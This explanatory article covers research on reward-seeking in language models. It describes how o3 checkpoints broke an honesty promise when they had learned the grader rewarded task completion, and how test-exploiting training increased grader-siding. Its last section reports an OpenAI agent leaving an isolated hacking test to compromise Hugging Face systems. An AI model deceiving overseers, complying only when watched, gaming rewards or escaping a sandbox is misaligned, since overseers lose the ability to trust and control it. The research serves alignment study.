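For a language model, the equivalent of "go right" may be "do what the grader rewards", where the grader is the program or model that scores answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the designers want, so the researchers needed a way to distinguish the two.

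They did this by changing what the models believed:

1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers option A and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers option B. The other set reverses the preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how often each chose option A.
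4. They subtracted the second rate from the first. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method needs two opposed authorities. In early trials with only one, models inferred that users would like whatever the grader liked, so the researchers could not tell whose preferences a model was following. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

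The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
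|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that honesty earned reward. A tester who saw only that result could easily have called it honest. When it had learned the opposite, it broke the promise in most cases, even though the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. This is a very clear case of superficial compliance, because the two copies differed only in what they had read about other people's preferences.

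The shift towards the grader also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which style of quotation mark to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Learning to cheat seems to have a similar effect. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

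The findings do not describe OpenAI's released o3, which went through safety training. They also cover only coding environments, and Højmark and colleagues accept that some feature of the documents could have favoured one authority. The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

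### Why more varied training may not solve the problem

The usual remedy when an agent learns the wrong goal is to vary its training environments. If the coin in a game appears in different places, an agent that always runs right will miss it and lose reward. Variety does not expose reward-seeking in the same way, because a model that works out what each grader rewards will score well in every environment.

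Variety could even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model that divides a model's attempts into two kinds. In a given environment, the average reward is

pS + (1 − p)L

where p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the rest. L stands for local skill, such as habits that work in one game but not in others. Reward-seeking can spread when S is greater than L, but training also raises L, and once the local skill catches up there is nothing left to gain from thinking about reward.

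An example with invented numbers shows how this race depends on the variety of training environments. Let p be 0.001, S be 0.6 and L be 0.4, and measure p and L on a log-odds scale, as the toy model does. The push on reward-seeking is then p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.0002, while the push on local skill is (1 − p)L(1 − L), or about 0.24. In a single environment, local skill gets 1,200 times the push and easily outpaces reward-seeking. Now suppose the model trains in 1,200 environments, reward-seeking learned in one carries over fully to all the others, and local skills do not carry over at all. The two pushes then start out equal. If reward-seeking starts out rarer, it needs more environments to match the push on local skill.

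The result depends on those assumptions. Honest problem-solving also carries over between environments, and if it does so just as well as reward-seeking does, training in varied environments gives reward-seeking no advantage. The toy model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and *Physics of RL* warns against taking the model's details too seriously before anyone has tested them.

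In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to test arguments that had mostly been qualitative. The framework predicts that spreading a fixed amount of training over more varied environments favours strategies that work in many of them, such as seeking reward. This would also favour an honest strategy that works in many environments, so the prediction does not settle which of the two will spread.

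Designers could include episodes in which nobody appears to be enforcing the norm, and score them secretly. This would penalise a model that complies only when it sees a supervisor, but not one that suspects a hidden grader in every training episode. Training also cannot correct what a model does in episodes that nobody scores.

### Hacking exercises

In a hacking exercise, an agent scores by breaking into systems, and the norm is to stay inside the exercise. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, recounts how an OpenAI agent broke that norm in July 2026. The agent left a supposedly isolated test of its hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions to see what they could do, so the incident is weak evidence about how the models behave with those restrictions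 in place. It also does not show whether anyone had trained the agent to stay inside the exercise.
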